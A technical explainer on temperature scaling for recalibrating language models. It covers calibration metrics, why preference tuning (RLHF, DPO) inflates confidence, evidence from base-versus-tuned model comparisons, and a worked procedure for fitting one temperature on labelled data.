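# Temperature scaling for recalibrating generative language models

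## What temperature does to a language model's confidence

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting the probabilities that a trained model assigns to its answers. It divides the model's raw scores by a single positive number, the temperature, just before they are converted to probabilities, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. A developer who chooses the temperature well can bring the model closer to being right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a 70% probability.

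Language models often need this correction because of how developers train them after building a base model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of text on a large body of writing. Most developers train the base model further on human judgements about which replies are better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those judgements to create a reward that the model is trained to maximise, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons. Both methods produce a preference-tuned model, whose probabilities are often too high. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's larger base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but RLHF models built from them were badly calibrated until the researchers divided their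 raw scores by 2.5. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that preference tuning also worsened calibration in Llama-70B, an open model from Meta.

### Reading a confidence off the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, the network computes a vector of internal activations called the hidden state, $h$. It then takes the product of $h$ with a learned vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Each product is a score, $z_v = w_v \cdot h$, and these scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

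$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator makes the terms sum to 1. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 3 to every logit, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leaves each probability unchanged.

Researchers mostly use multiple-choice questions to measure a language model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues give the model the question, then the options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, then the word "Answer:". The next token should be one of the letters, so the probability of each letter serves as the probability of that answer, and the largest is the model's confidence. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) also treats question answering as predicting one token.

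Papers differ in which tokens they include in the softmax denominator. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) includes only the valid option letters, so the options' probabilities sum to 1. The formula in *Thermometer* includes the whole vocabulary. At ordinary temperatures the two methods may barely differ, since a model that follows the format puts little probability on anything except the letters. At high temperatures they can differ more, because the full-vocabulary softmax also spreads probability over many thousands of tokens that are not options. The worked examples below use only the option letters.

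Calibration also depends on how the question is formatted. If the model has to write its answer out in full, the probability of a correct answer is split among different phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Having the model answer with an option's letter avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration with the default format of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, in which the model must reproduce the full text of an option. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, even in their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. Confidence measurements therefore apply to a particular combination of model and prompt format, and a temperature that suits one format may not suit another.

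### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Their formal condition is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

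No finite test can check that directly, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two answers share exactly the same value. The usual way round is to sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

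$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total. Take twenty invented answers that fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
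| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The last column sums to 0.235, so the ECE is 23.5%. A cruder measure, the gap between overall average confidence (78.5%) and overall accuracy (65%), is only 13.5 points because the model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, and these errors partly cancel. The ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so errors in different bins can't cancel.

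Published ECE figures depend on how the researchers grouped predictions into bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

One limitation follows from the definition of calibration itself. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, without ever distinguishing a wet day from a dry one. Two other scores penalise that kind of emptiness. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer:

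$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(\text{correct answer})$$

Using natural logarithms, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.11 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and 4.6 when it gives it 1%, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Expected NLL is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which is why it is the usual loss for choosing a temperature.

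The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except their honest estimate. For each forecast it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, over all the possible outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(p_{ik} - o_{ik})^2$$

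where $o_{ik}$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Brier's own illustration has ten forecasts and three rainy days. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, although on those ten days its calibration would have been perfect. Many later papers use a shorter version, which Kadavath and colleagues also adopt. They take only the probability that a given answer is correct, subtract 1 if it is correct or 0 if it isn't, and square the result. That version runs from 0 to 1, and for a yes-or-no event it is exactly half of Brier's original, so a reader comparing Brier scores across papers needs to know which one the researchers computed.

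### Dividing the logits

Temperature scaling puts one number, $T > 0$, into the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the original model. Suppose a model has produced the following logits for a four-option question.

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logit ÷ 2.5 | Probability at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 91.8% | 2.0 | 64.4% |
| B | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1.0 | 23.7% |
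| C | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 8.7% |
| D | −2.5 | 0.05% | −1.0 | 3.2% |

The answer is still A, but the confidence has fallen from 92% to 64%. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds between any two options by $T$. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2.5 therefore reduces the log odds of A over B from 2.5 to 1, so A goes from about 12.2 times as probable as B to 2.7 times as probable.

Someone who has only the probabilities, without the logits, can do the same calculation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, set out why. The logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every option, and the softmax ignores such constants, before or after the division by $T$. So the log-probabilities can stand in for the logits, and the formula becomes

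$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1. For the table above, the power is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The four probabilities become 0.966, 0.356, 0.131 and 0.048, which sum to 1.501. Dividing 0.966 by 1.501 gives 0.644, as before.

Whether 64% or 92% is the better confidence depends on how often such answers are correct. The higher temperature raises the question's NLL from 0.09 to 0.44 if A is correct and lowers it from 2.59 to 1.44 if B is correct. Over many questions with exactly these logits, where the correct answer is always A or B, the higher temperature gives a lower average NLL when B is correct more than about 24% of the time.

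The statistician David Cox seems to have been the first to use the idea behind temperature scaling, in 1958, as a test of yes-or-no forecasts. He fitted a logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts and examined the slope, which corresponds to $1/T$. A slope below 1 meant that the probabilities "vary too much", which is now called overconfidence, and a slope above 1 meant that they did not vary enough. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, point out that Cox called the slope a measure of spread, not calibration. To show why the difference matters, they added 30 mm Hg to every prediction of a blood-pressure equation, which ruined the predictions but left the slope at 1.015. Temperature came into machine learning from statistical physics, and by 2015 researchers were using it to generate text and to train small networks to imitate large ones. Guo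 and colleagues proposed it as a calibration method for neural networks in 2017, and knew of no earlier use for that purpose. They described it as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, a 1999 method that fits both a slope and an offset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

### What is proved for a single prediction

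Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the model's top answer is the same at every temperature. Temperature scaling therefore can't lower accuracy when the model gives its top answer, but it can't correct wrong answers either. Other corrections can lower accuracy. Histogram binning, for instance, replaces each predicted probability with the frequency at which similar predictions proved correct. When Guo and colleagues applied it to one network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate rose from 22.6% to 48.3%. With temperature scaling, it stayed at 22.6%.

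Uncertainty, meanwhile, moves in one direction. The standard measure of it is the entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. In the four-option example it rises from 0.31 at $T = 1$ to 0.95 at $T = 2.5$, against a maximum of 1.39. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that this always happens. Rewritten in terms of $T$, their result is

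$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\text{Var}_T(z)}{T^3}$$

where $\text{Var}_T(z)$ is the variance of the logits when one draws an option at random from the probabilities at temperature $T$. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the logits are equal, in which case there is nothing left to soften. At the extremes, the probabilities approach an even split as $T$ grows without limit, and as $T$ approaches zero a single top answer takes everything.

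The choice of entropy as the measure of uncertainty matters little. An older theorem, which Mattei and Loureiro trace to work from 1965, covers a whole family of measures of spread, and it implies that the probability of the top answer can only fall as $T$ rises. They also restate a geometrical result that applies when the model's original distribution has a single top answer and gives every option some probability. Among all distributions with a particular desired entropy, the temperature-scaled version is the closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. By that measure, temperature scaling reaches the desired level of uncertainty while changing the model's probabilities as little as possible, though it generally would not be optimal under other measures of distance.

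These guarantees apply to single predictions, and the entropy of a whole text generated token by token can behave differently. Even in plain classification, the guarantees do not extend to averages. Raising the temperature makes each prediction more even, but the average of the predicted probabilities over a large set of questions may become more lopsided.

A correction with more parameters can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues tested matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of offsets. For 100 classes, this means fitting 10,100 numbers instead of the one in temperature scaling. On the CIFAR-100 network above, matrix scaling raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% and the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. Guo and colleagues attributed this to having so many parameters that the correction overfit the small calibration set,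 the held-out examples used to fit it.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a scaler of the form $Wz + b$ keeps the top answer for every possible set of logits, and keeps ties as ties, then it is temperature scaling, apart from an amount added equally to all the logits, which the softmax ignores. The proof applies the scaler to simple inputs. When all logits are zero, every option ties, so the offsets in $b$ must all be equal to preserve the tie. Inputs in which two or three logits tie for the top then show that $W$ can only multiply every logit by the same number and add a shared shift. An input with one raised logit shows that this multiplier, which equals $1/T$, must be positive.

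Any linear correction with more freedom than a temperature must change the top answer for some logits. Richer scalers can still work well in practice. Mattei and Loureiro note that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if researchers regularise it carefully by penalising extreme parameter values during fitting. In the CIFAR-100 test, a version with one multiplier and one offset per class left the error rate practically unchanged. But a developer who wants both more flexibility and a guarantee that the top answers won't change has to use a nonlinear correction, such as a temperature that depends on the input. This method still divides each prediction's logits by one positive number, which preserves the top answer, but it can soften some predictions more than others.

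### Choosing text and correcting probabilities

Temperature in language models is best known as a setting for generating text. A model writes a reply by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, and the temperature controls how likely it is to draw less probable tokens. Users set it by hand to suit their preferences. In recalibration, the developer typically fits the temperature to data and uses the same formula to adjust the probability that accompanies an answer.

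Changing the temperature can change accuracy when a program samples its answers, but not when it only recalibrates. In the four-option question, a program that draws its answer at random returns A in about 92 draws out of 100 at $T = 1$ and about 64 at $T = 2.5$, so if A is correct, the higher setting produces more wrong answers. A program that recalibrates returns A at both settings and changes only the confidence it reports. A developer can also use two temperatures at once, for example a low one for writing the reply and a high one for reporting how likely it is to be right.

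By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, computes the log-probabilities it returns from the original logits, before it applies the sampling temperature. Setting the sampling temperature to 2.5 therefore doesn't soften the confidences it returns. An earlier version of vLLM's sampler computed the log-probabilities after applying the temperature.

Several companies no longer let users set the temperature of their newer models. According to Nette's developer documentation page *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set a temperature, while Gemini ignores the setting, as does DeepSeek in its reasoning mode. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, silently ignores it for Claude Sonnet 5. Recalibration is still possible without this setting if a service returns the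 probabilities of the answer options, because anyone can then raise them to the power $1/T$ and renormalise them.

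## Why preference tuning inflates confidence and how much one temperature can undo

Kadavath and colleagues mostly study base models, but they also ran what they describe as a quick experiment to recalibrate an RLHF model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless. The model's poor calibration didn't surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

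Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature in all three evaluations. It could hardly have corrected the models' confidence in all three if RLHF had distorted it differently in each. Earlier tests of gender bias at Anthropic support this, because RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Still, three evaluations of one company's 2022 models are thin evidence, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

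### When a reward acts like a temperature

There is a simple theoretical case in which preference tuning amounts to lowering the temperature. RLHF does not maximise reward alone. It also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which for now can be the base model. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $p_0$ is the base model's distribution over responses, $p$ is the tuned model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

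$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $p = p^*$. So the ideal tuned model gives each response its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. DPO aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model.

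Now suppose that part of the reward goes to responses the base model already found probable, so that $r(y) = \alpha \log p_0(y) + u(y)$, where $u$ is everything else that raters care about. Then

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power is the same as changing the temperature, and here the power is above 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive. The tuned model is therefore a sharpened copy of the base model, with an additional tilt from $u$. Choosing $T = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ removes the sharpening:

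$$p^*(y)^{1/T} \propto p_0(y)\; e^{u(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The table uses a question with four possible answers and the invented values $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which make the power exactly 2.5. It shows what happens when $u$ is the same for every answer, and when it is 0.1 higher for B.

| Option | Base model | Tuned, equal u | Same, at T = 2.5 | Tuned, u favours B | Same, at T = 2.5 |
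|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If the base model was calibrated on questions like this, A is right 60% of the time, but the tuned model gives it a probability of 92%. When $u$ is equal across the options, a temperature of 2.5 recovers the base model's probabilities exactly. When $u$ favours B, the same temperature reduces the bias toward B but leaves B at 27% instead of 20%. No other temperature does better on every option. A temperature of about 1.59 would restore A's odds over B to 3 to 1, but A's odds over C would be about 17 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

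Whether the remaining tilt toward B is an error depends on why raters rewarded B. If they knew it was correct, the tuned model has learned something and should keep the tilt, but if they rewarded B for sounding more assured, the model has a bias that temperature scaling can't correct.

### Do raters reward typical text?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) gives a reason why the reward might contain the base model's log-probability. Psychologists have long found that people like text more, and find it more believable, when it is familiar and easy to process, and the paper calls the resulting preference typicality bias. A base model's log-probability is a convenient measure of how typical a text is, so the paper models the reward as true usefulness plus $\alpha$ times that log-probability, and derives the power law above. It uses this result to explain why tuned models write such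 repetitive jokes and stories, but the same mathematics applies to their overconfidence.

Their best evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the log-probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, with standard errors of 0.07. As a response's advantage in typicality rises from one standard deviation below average to one above, its predicted chance of getting the higher rating rises by 17 to 19 percentage points. The estimate fell only to between 0.46 and 0.49 when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

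A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* is weaker. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This test did not match the responses for correctness, so the models may simply have favoured better answers. The preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 instead of people.

The HelpSteer result is good evidence that $\alpha$ is positive, but it isn't enough to predict how much sharpening to expect. The estimate of 0.57 is a weight on the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs a weight on the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a power of 6.7. But for a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the sum, which gives a power of only 1.06.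 The implied sharpening therefore ranges from drastic to almost none, depending on the length of the response.

Overconfidence can also arise when raters are unbiased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a reward model that reproduces human preferences perfectly. Suppose people prefer one of two responses 70% of the time, and the base model assigns both the same probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal tuned model raises the 7-to-3 odds to the tenth power and gives the preferred response a probability above 99%. A temperature of 10 would restore the 70%. But on prompts where the base model already favoured one response, that temperature would also reduce the base model's odds to their tenth root, leaving them almost even. The paper adds that real reward models are often imperfect, in which case $\beta$ may help by correcting the scale of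 the rewards.

### From the ideal optimum to a trained model

The derivation applies to whole responses, but a temperature divides the logits of a single token. The difference matters unless the response is only one token long, such as a letter answer. Suppose a base model begins its reply with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" it always writes the same sentence, and after "No" it chooses evenly among ten. The one "Yes" reply has a probability of 0.5 and each "No" reply has 0.05. Raising these to the power 2.5 and renormalising gives the "Yes" reply 97%, because each "No" reply was originally a tenth as probable. Dividing the first token's logits by 2.5 lowers "Yes" only to 80%, and no finite temperature returns it to 50%.

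Developers mostly tune chat models on replies much longer than a single answer letter. A temperature fitted to answer letters is therefore a useful summary of how overconfident the model is, but not a measurement of $1 + \alpha/\beta$. The reference model for preference tuning has also usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example replies. Reversing the sharpening would then return the SFT model's confidence, including any errors in it.

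Training may also miss the optimum. For each pair of responses, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ is how far training has raised the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The slope of this loss, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, approaches zero as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that training therefore keeps increasing $\Delta$ for as long as it runs. They are right about pairs with one recorded verdict, but if the dataset recorded disagreement among raters, the opposing verdicts would balance at a finite $\Delta$.

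To see the effect of longer training, they tuned the open model Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. They measured the confidence of each written answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The ECE rose from 28.2% after the first epoch to 41.0% after the tenth, partly because accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. With a version of DPO that limits the gap, accuracy stayed at about 47.6%, but the ECE still rose from 27.9% to 36.3% because confidence grew.

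*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a different kind of failure when training only marks each output as valid or invalid. The network may be unable to represent the true optimum. Among the distributions it can represent, a small enough $\beta$ favours the one that produces valid outputs most often, however little of the base model's variety it keeps. The model may then collapse onto a handful of outputs. The prediction is qualitative. The collapsed distribution need not resemble any power of the base distribution, and if it doesn't, no temperature would reverse the collapse.

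### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned counterparts, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. The tuned models had a higher average ECE than their base models at every size.

To find out why, they separated two kinds of uncertainty. Format uncertainty is about how the model will begin its reply: with a choice, or with something like "Let's think step by step". Answer uncertainty is about which option it will choose, given that it begins with a choice. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the two:

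$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

where $F$ is the format. If a model has a 40% chance of starting with a letter, and picks A in 70% of those cases, the raw probability of A is 28%. A researcher who takes that as the model's confidence will conclude that it is far less sure than it is.

He et al. found that base models shown no example questions put little probability on any of the answer letters and looked underconfident. Five worked examples in the prompt taught them the format, and their confidence then matched their accuracy well. Examples also changed the tuned models' format preferences but did little for their calibration, because their uncertainty about the answers had changed too.

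When answers are written as "(A)", the probability of the opening bracket reflects uncertainty about the format and the probability of the letter reflects uncertainty about the answer, so the researchers could follow the two separately. They tracked both through two complete tuning pipelines, measuring confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In AlpacaFarm, which takes a 7-billion-parameter Llama through SFT and then reinforcement learning, confidence rose at every stage. In Zephyr, which starts from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only tuned model that kept its base model's calibration.

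Real tuning data mixes answers and formats, so He and colleagues also designed an artificial task that let them change one at a time. The model picks which of four options contains a particular English word. Llama 7B got about 70% of these questions right before training. The team trained it in six different ways, then measured its confidence on MMLU.

| Scheme | What the training targeted | Result on MMLU |
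|---|---|---|
| SFT-Format | The opening bracket only | Close to the base model with examples |
| SFT-Choice | The letter only | Overconfident |
| SFT-Mixed | The bracket and the letter | Overconfident |
| DPO-Format | "(A)" over "It's (A)", with the same choice | Close to the base model with examples |
| DPO-Choice | One letter over another, in the same format | The most overconfident |
| DPO-Mixed | Choice and format together | Overconfident |

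The results for the format schemes fit the formula for the ideal optimum. A reward for format alone is the same whichever letter the model picks, so it multiplies every option's probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are renormalised.

In the choice schemes, practice at finding a word in a list made the model more confident on exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry, though it taught the model nothing about them. A global temperature might undo this kind of general inflation, although He and colleagues found that the best temperature varied between tasks. Each training question had one correct option, so raters' taste for typical text couldn't have caused the inflation, and typicality bias can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

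### Evidence from newer models

Tuning still inflates confidence in more recent open models, though developers have changed their methods a good deal since 2023. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with both the plain prompt they gave the base model and its own chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's.

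| Model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, plain prompt | Tuned ECE, chat template | Accuracy, base to tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% | 62.8% to 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 74.0% to 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 67.7% to 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% | 81.4% to 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% | 49.5% to 58.1% |
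| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% | 73.0% to 74.5% |

Tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy improved in every pair, so falling accuracy can't explain the increase. The effect varied widely across models. Llama 3.1 70B needs only a mild correction, while tuned Gemma 3 4B assigns near-certainty to nearly every answer and is wrong on more than 40% of them. The two models therefore need different temperatures.

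The scores Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report probably cover only the answer the model chose, although the paper describes them as covering all four options. Their Brier score for tuned Gemma 3 4B with the chat template is 0.416, and an average over four options could not be that high at 58% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues found the same direction of change on factual questions that models answer in their own words. Across five pairs of models, the ECE was between 1.7% and 9.7% before tuning and between 26.2% and 40.0% after it. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common. These multiples are uncertain. The increase for Qwen3-8B was 35-fold in one comparison and 10-fold in another, and all five tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate than their base models. The chat template accounts for some of the increase, but in the three pairs they tested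 without it, these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common after tuning.

Comparisons of base and finished models can't show which stage of tuning is responsible, and studies that separate the stages disagree. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far models' outputs depart from the frequencies they are supposed to follow. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers published a model from each stage, the departure grew at every stage. It was also larger in the tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 than in its base model, although Mistral's public description mentions SFT but not RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that SFT can leave outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset. The effect of preference tuning also varies between models. When Huang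 and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen3-8B, the gap between its top two logits did not keep growing as it had in Mistral-7B.

In models that write out their reasoning before answering, tuning can also change which tokens' confidence is useful. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a Qwen model trained with SFT was more confident in correct than in incorrect reasoning almost from start to finish. After reinforcement learning, confidence early in the reasoning was a weak guide to correctness, but confidence over the finished reasoning was useful for choosing among answers.

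The most direct test of whether training merely sharpens a model comes from chess, where researchers can list every legal move and compare its probability before and after training. If training only sharpens the model, the new log-probabilities should be a fixed multiple of the old ones, apart from a constant. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in small language models that they had trained on human games, then on worked puzzle solutions, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. The training didn't use human preferences, so the result may not carry over to RLHF.

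Reinforcement learning sharpened the model on average. The single power that best turned the old probabilities into the new ones was 1.05 after 50 training steps and 1.35 after 750, but at 750 steps this power accounted for only 17% of the difference between them. When Shen, Li and colleagues fitted a separate power to each position, the median was 1.72, and the middle half ranged from 1.14 to 2.81. Even these accounted for only about half of the difference at a typical position.

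The rest came from changes in how the model ranked moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked first. On harder ones, it lifted some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three, but in other positions it raised the probability of a wrong move that was already ranked first. A temperature can reduce the excess confidence in a wrong move, but it can't rank the correct move above it.

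## Fitting one temperature on labelled data

The standard way to choose a temperature is to try different values on questions with known answers and keep the one with the lowest NLL. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prediction to calibrate. The developer settles on a model, a prompt format and a type of question, since changing any of these can change the best temperature.
2. Collect labelled examples that the model did not see in training. They should resemble the questions it will face in use. Most form the calibration set, and the rest are for testing.
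3. Run the model once on every example and store the logits.
4. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average NLL on the calibration set.
5. Freeze that temperature, then measure the ECE, NLL and Brier score on the test examples.

The model runs only in the third step, and everything after that is arithmetic that takes little compute. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) worked with Laya, a small model that picks from a list of options without generating text. All their calculations on 1,065 questions took about 21 milliseconds, and they describe labelling the examples as the real work.

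Storing logits is safer than storing rounded probabilities. Khan and Misri had only probabilities rounded to four decimals. Among questions with eleven or more options, 99% had at least one option recorded as zero, which has no finite logarithm. The fitted temperature was 4.20 when they replaced the zeros with $10^{-9}$ and 2.25 when they used $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

The test in the fifth step applies only to questions like those in the calibration set. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that temperature scaling gave most of its models their lowest ECE when the calibration and test sets came from the same domain, but gave inconsistent results otherwise.

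### Why the search is easy

The mathematics is simpler in terms of $s = 1/T$, the number that multiplies the logits. If $z_{ik}$ is the logit of option $k$ on question $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct option, the average NLL is

$$L(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \sum_k e^{s z_{ik}} - s\, z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

Its slope is

$$L'(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[z_i] - z_{i y_i}\Bigr)$$

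where $\mathbb{E}_s[z_i]$ is the average logit when one draws an option at random from the scaled probabilities. Differentiating again gives the average variance of the logits under those probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so $L$ is convex in $1/T$. Its graph has a single valley, and a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. As a function of $T$ itself the curve need not be convex, but it still has only one valley.

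At the temperature that minimises the NLL, the slope is zero, so the logit of the correct option is, on average, exactly what the model's probabilities imply. Mattei and Loureiro express the same condition in terms of cross-entropy (another name for the NLL). The observed cross-entropy is calculated from the real answers, and the expected cross-entropy is the average NLL if the correct answers were random draws from the model's probabilities. The two are equal at the best temperature. If the observed value is higher than the expected one, the temperature is too low, and if it is lower, the temperature is too high.

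Bisection is therefore enough to find the minimum. It starts with one temperature that is too low and one that is too high, checks the sign of the slope halfway between them, and keeps the half that contains the minimum. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses 30 such steps, starting with $\log(1/T)$ between −16 and 16, which narrows the range to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Guo and colleagues instead used a conjugate gradient solver, which needed about ten iterations. Khan and Misri computed the NLL at 60 temperatures about 8% apart, a spacing finer than the sampling noise in their estimates.

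### A worked fit

Suppose that on every four-option question a model gives its top answer a logit of 4.5 and each of the three rivals a logit of 0. Its confidence is

$$\frac{e^{4.5}}{e^{4.5} + 3} = 0.968$$

but its accuracy is only 70%. When it is wrong, each rival is equally likely to be correct.

The slope of the NLL in this case is $4.5 \times (\text{confidence} - 0.70)$, which is zero when confidence is 70%. That requires $e^{4.5/T} = 7$, so $T = 4.5/\ln 7 \approx 2.31$.

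| T | Confidence | Observed cross-entropy (NLL) | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 1.383 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 0.950 | 0.815 |
| 2.31 | 70.0% | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| 3 | 59.9% | 0.962 | 1.114 |

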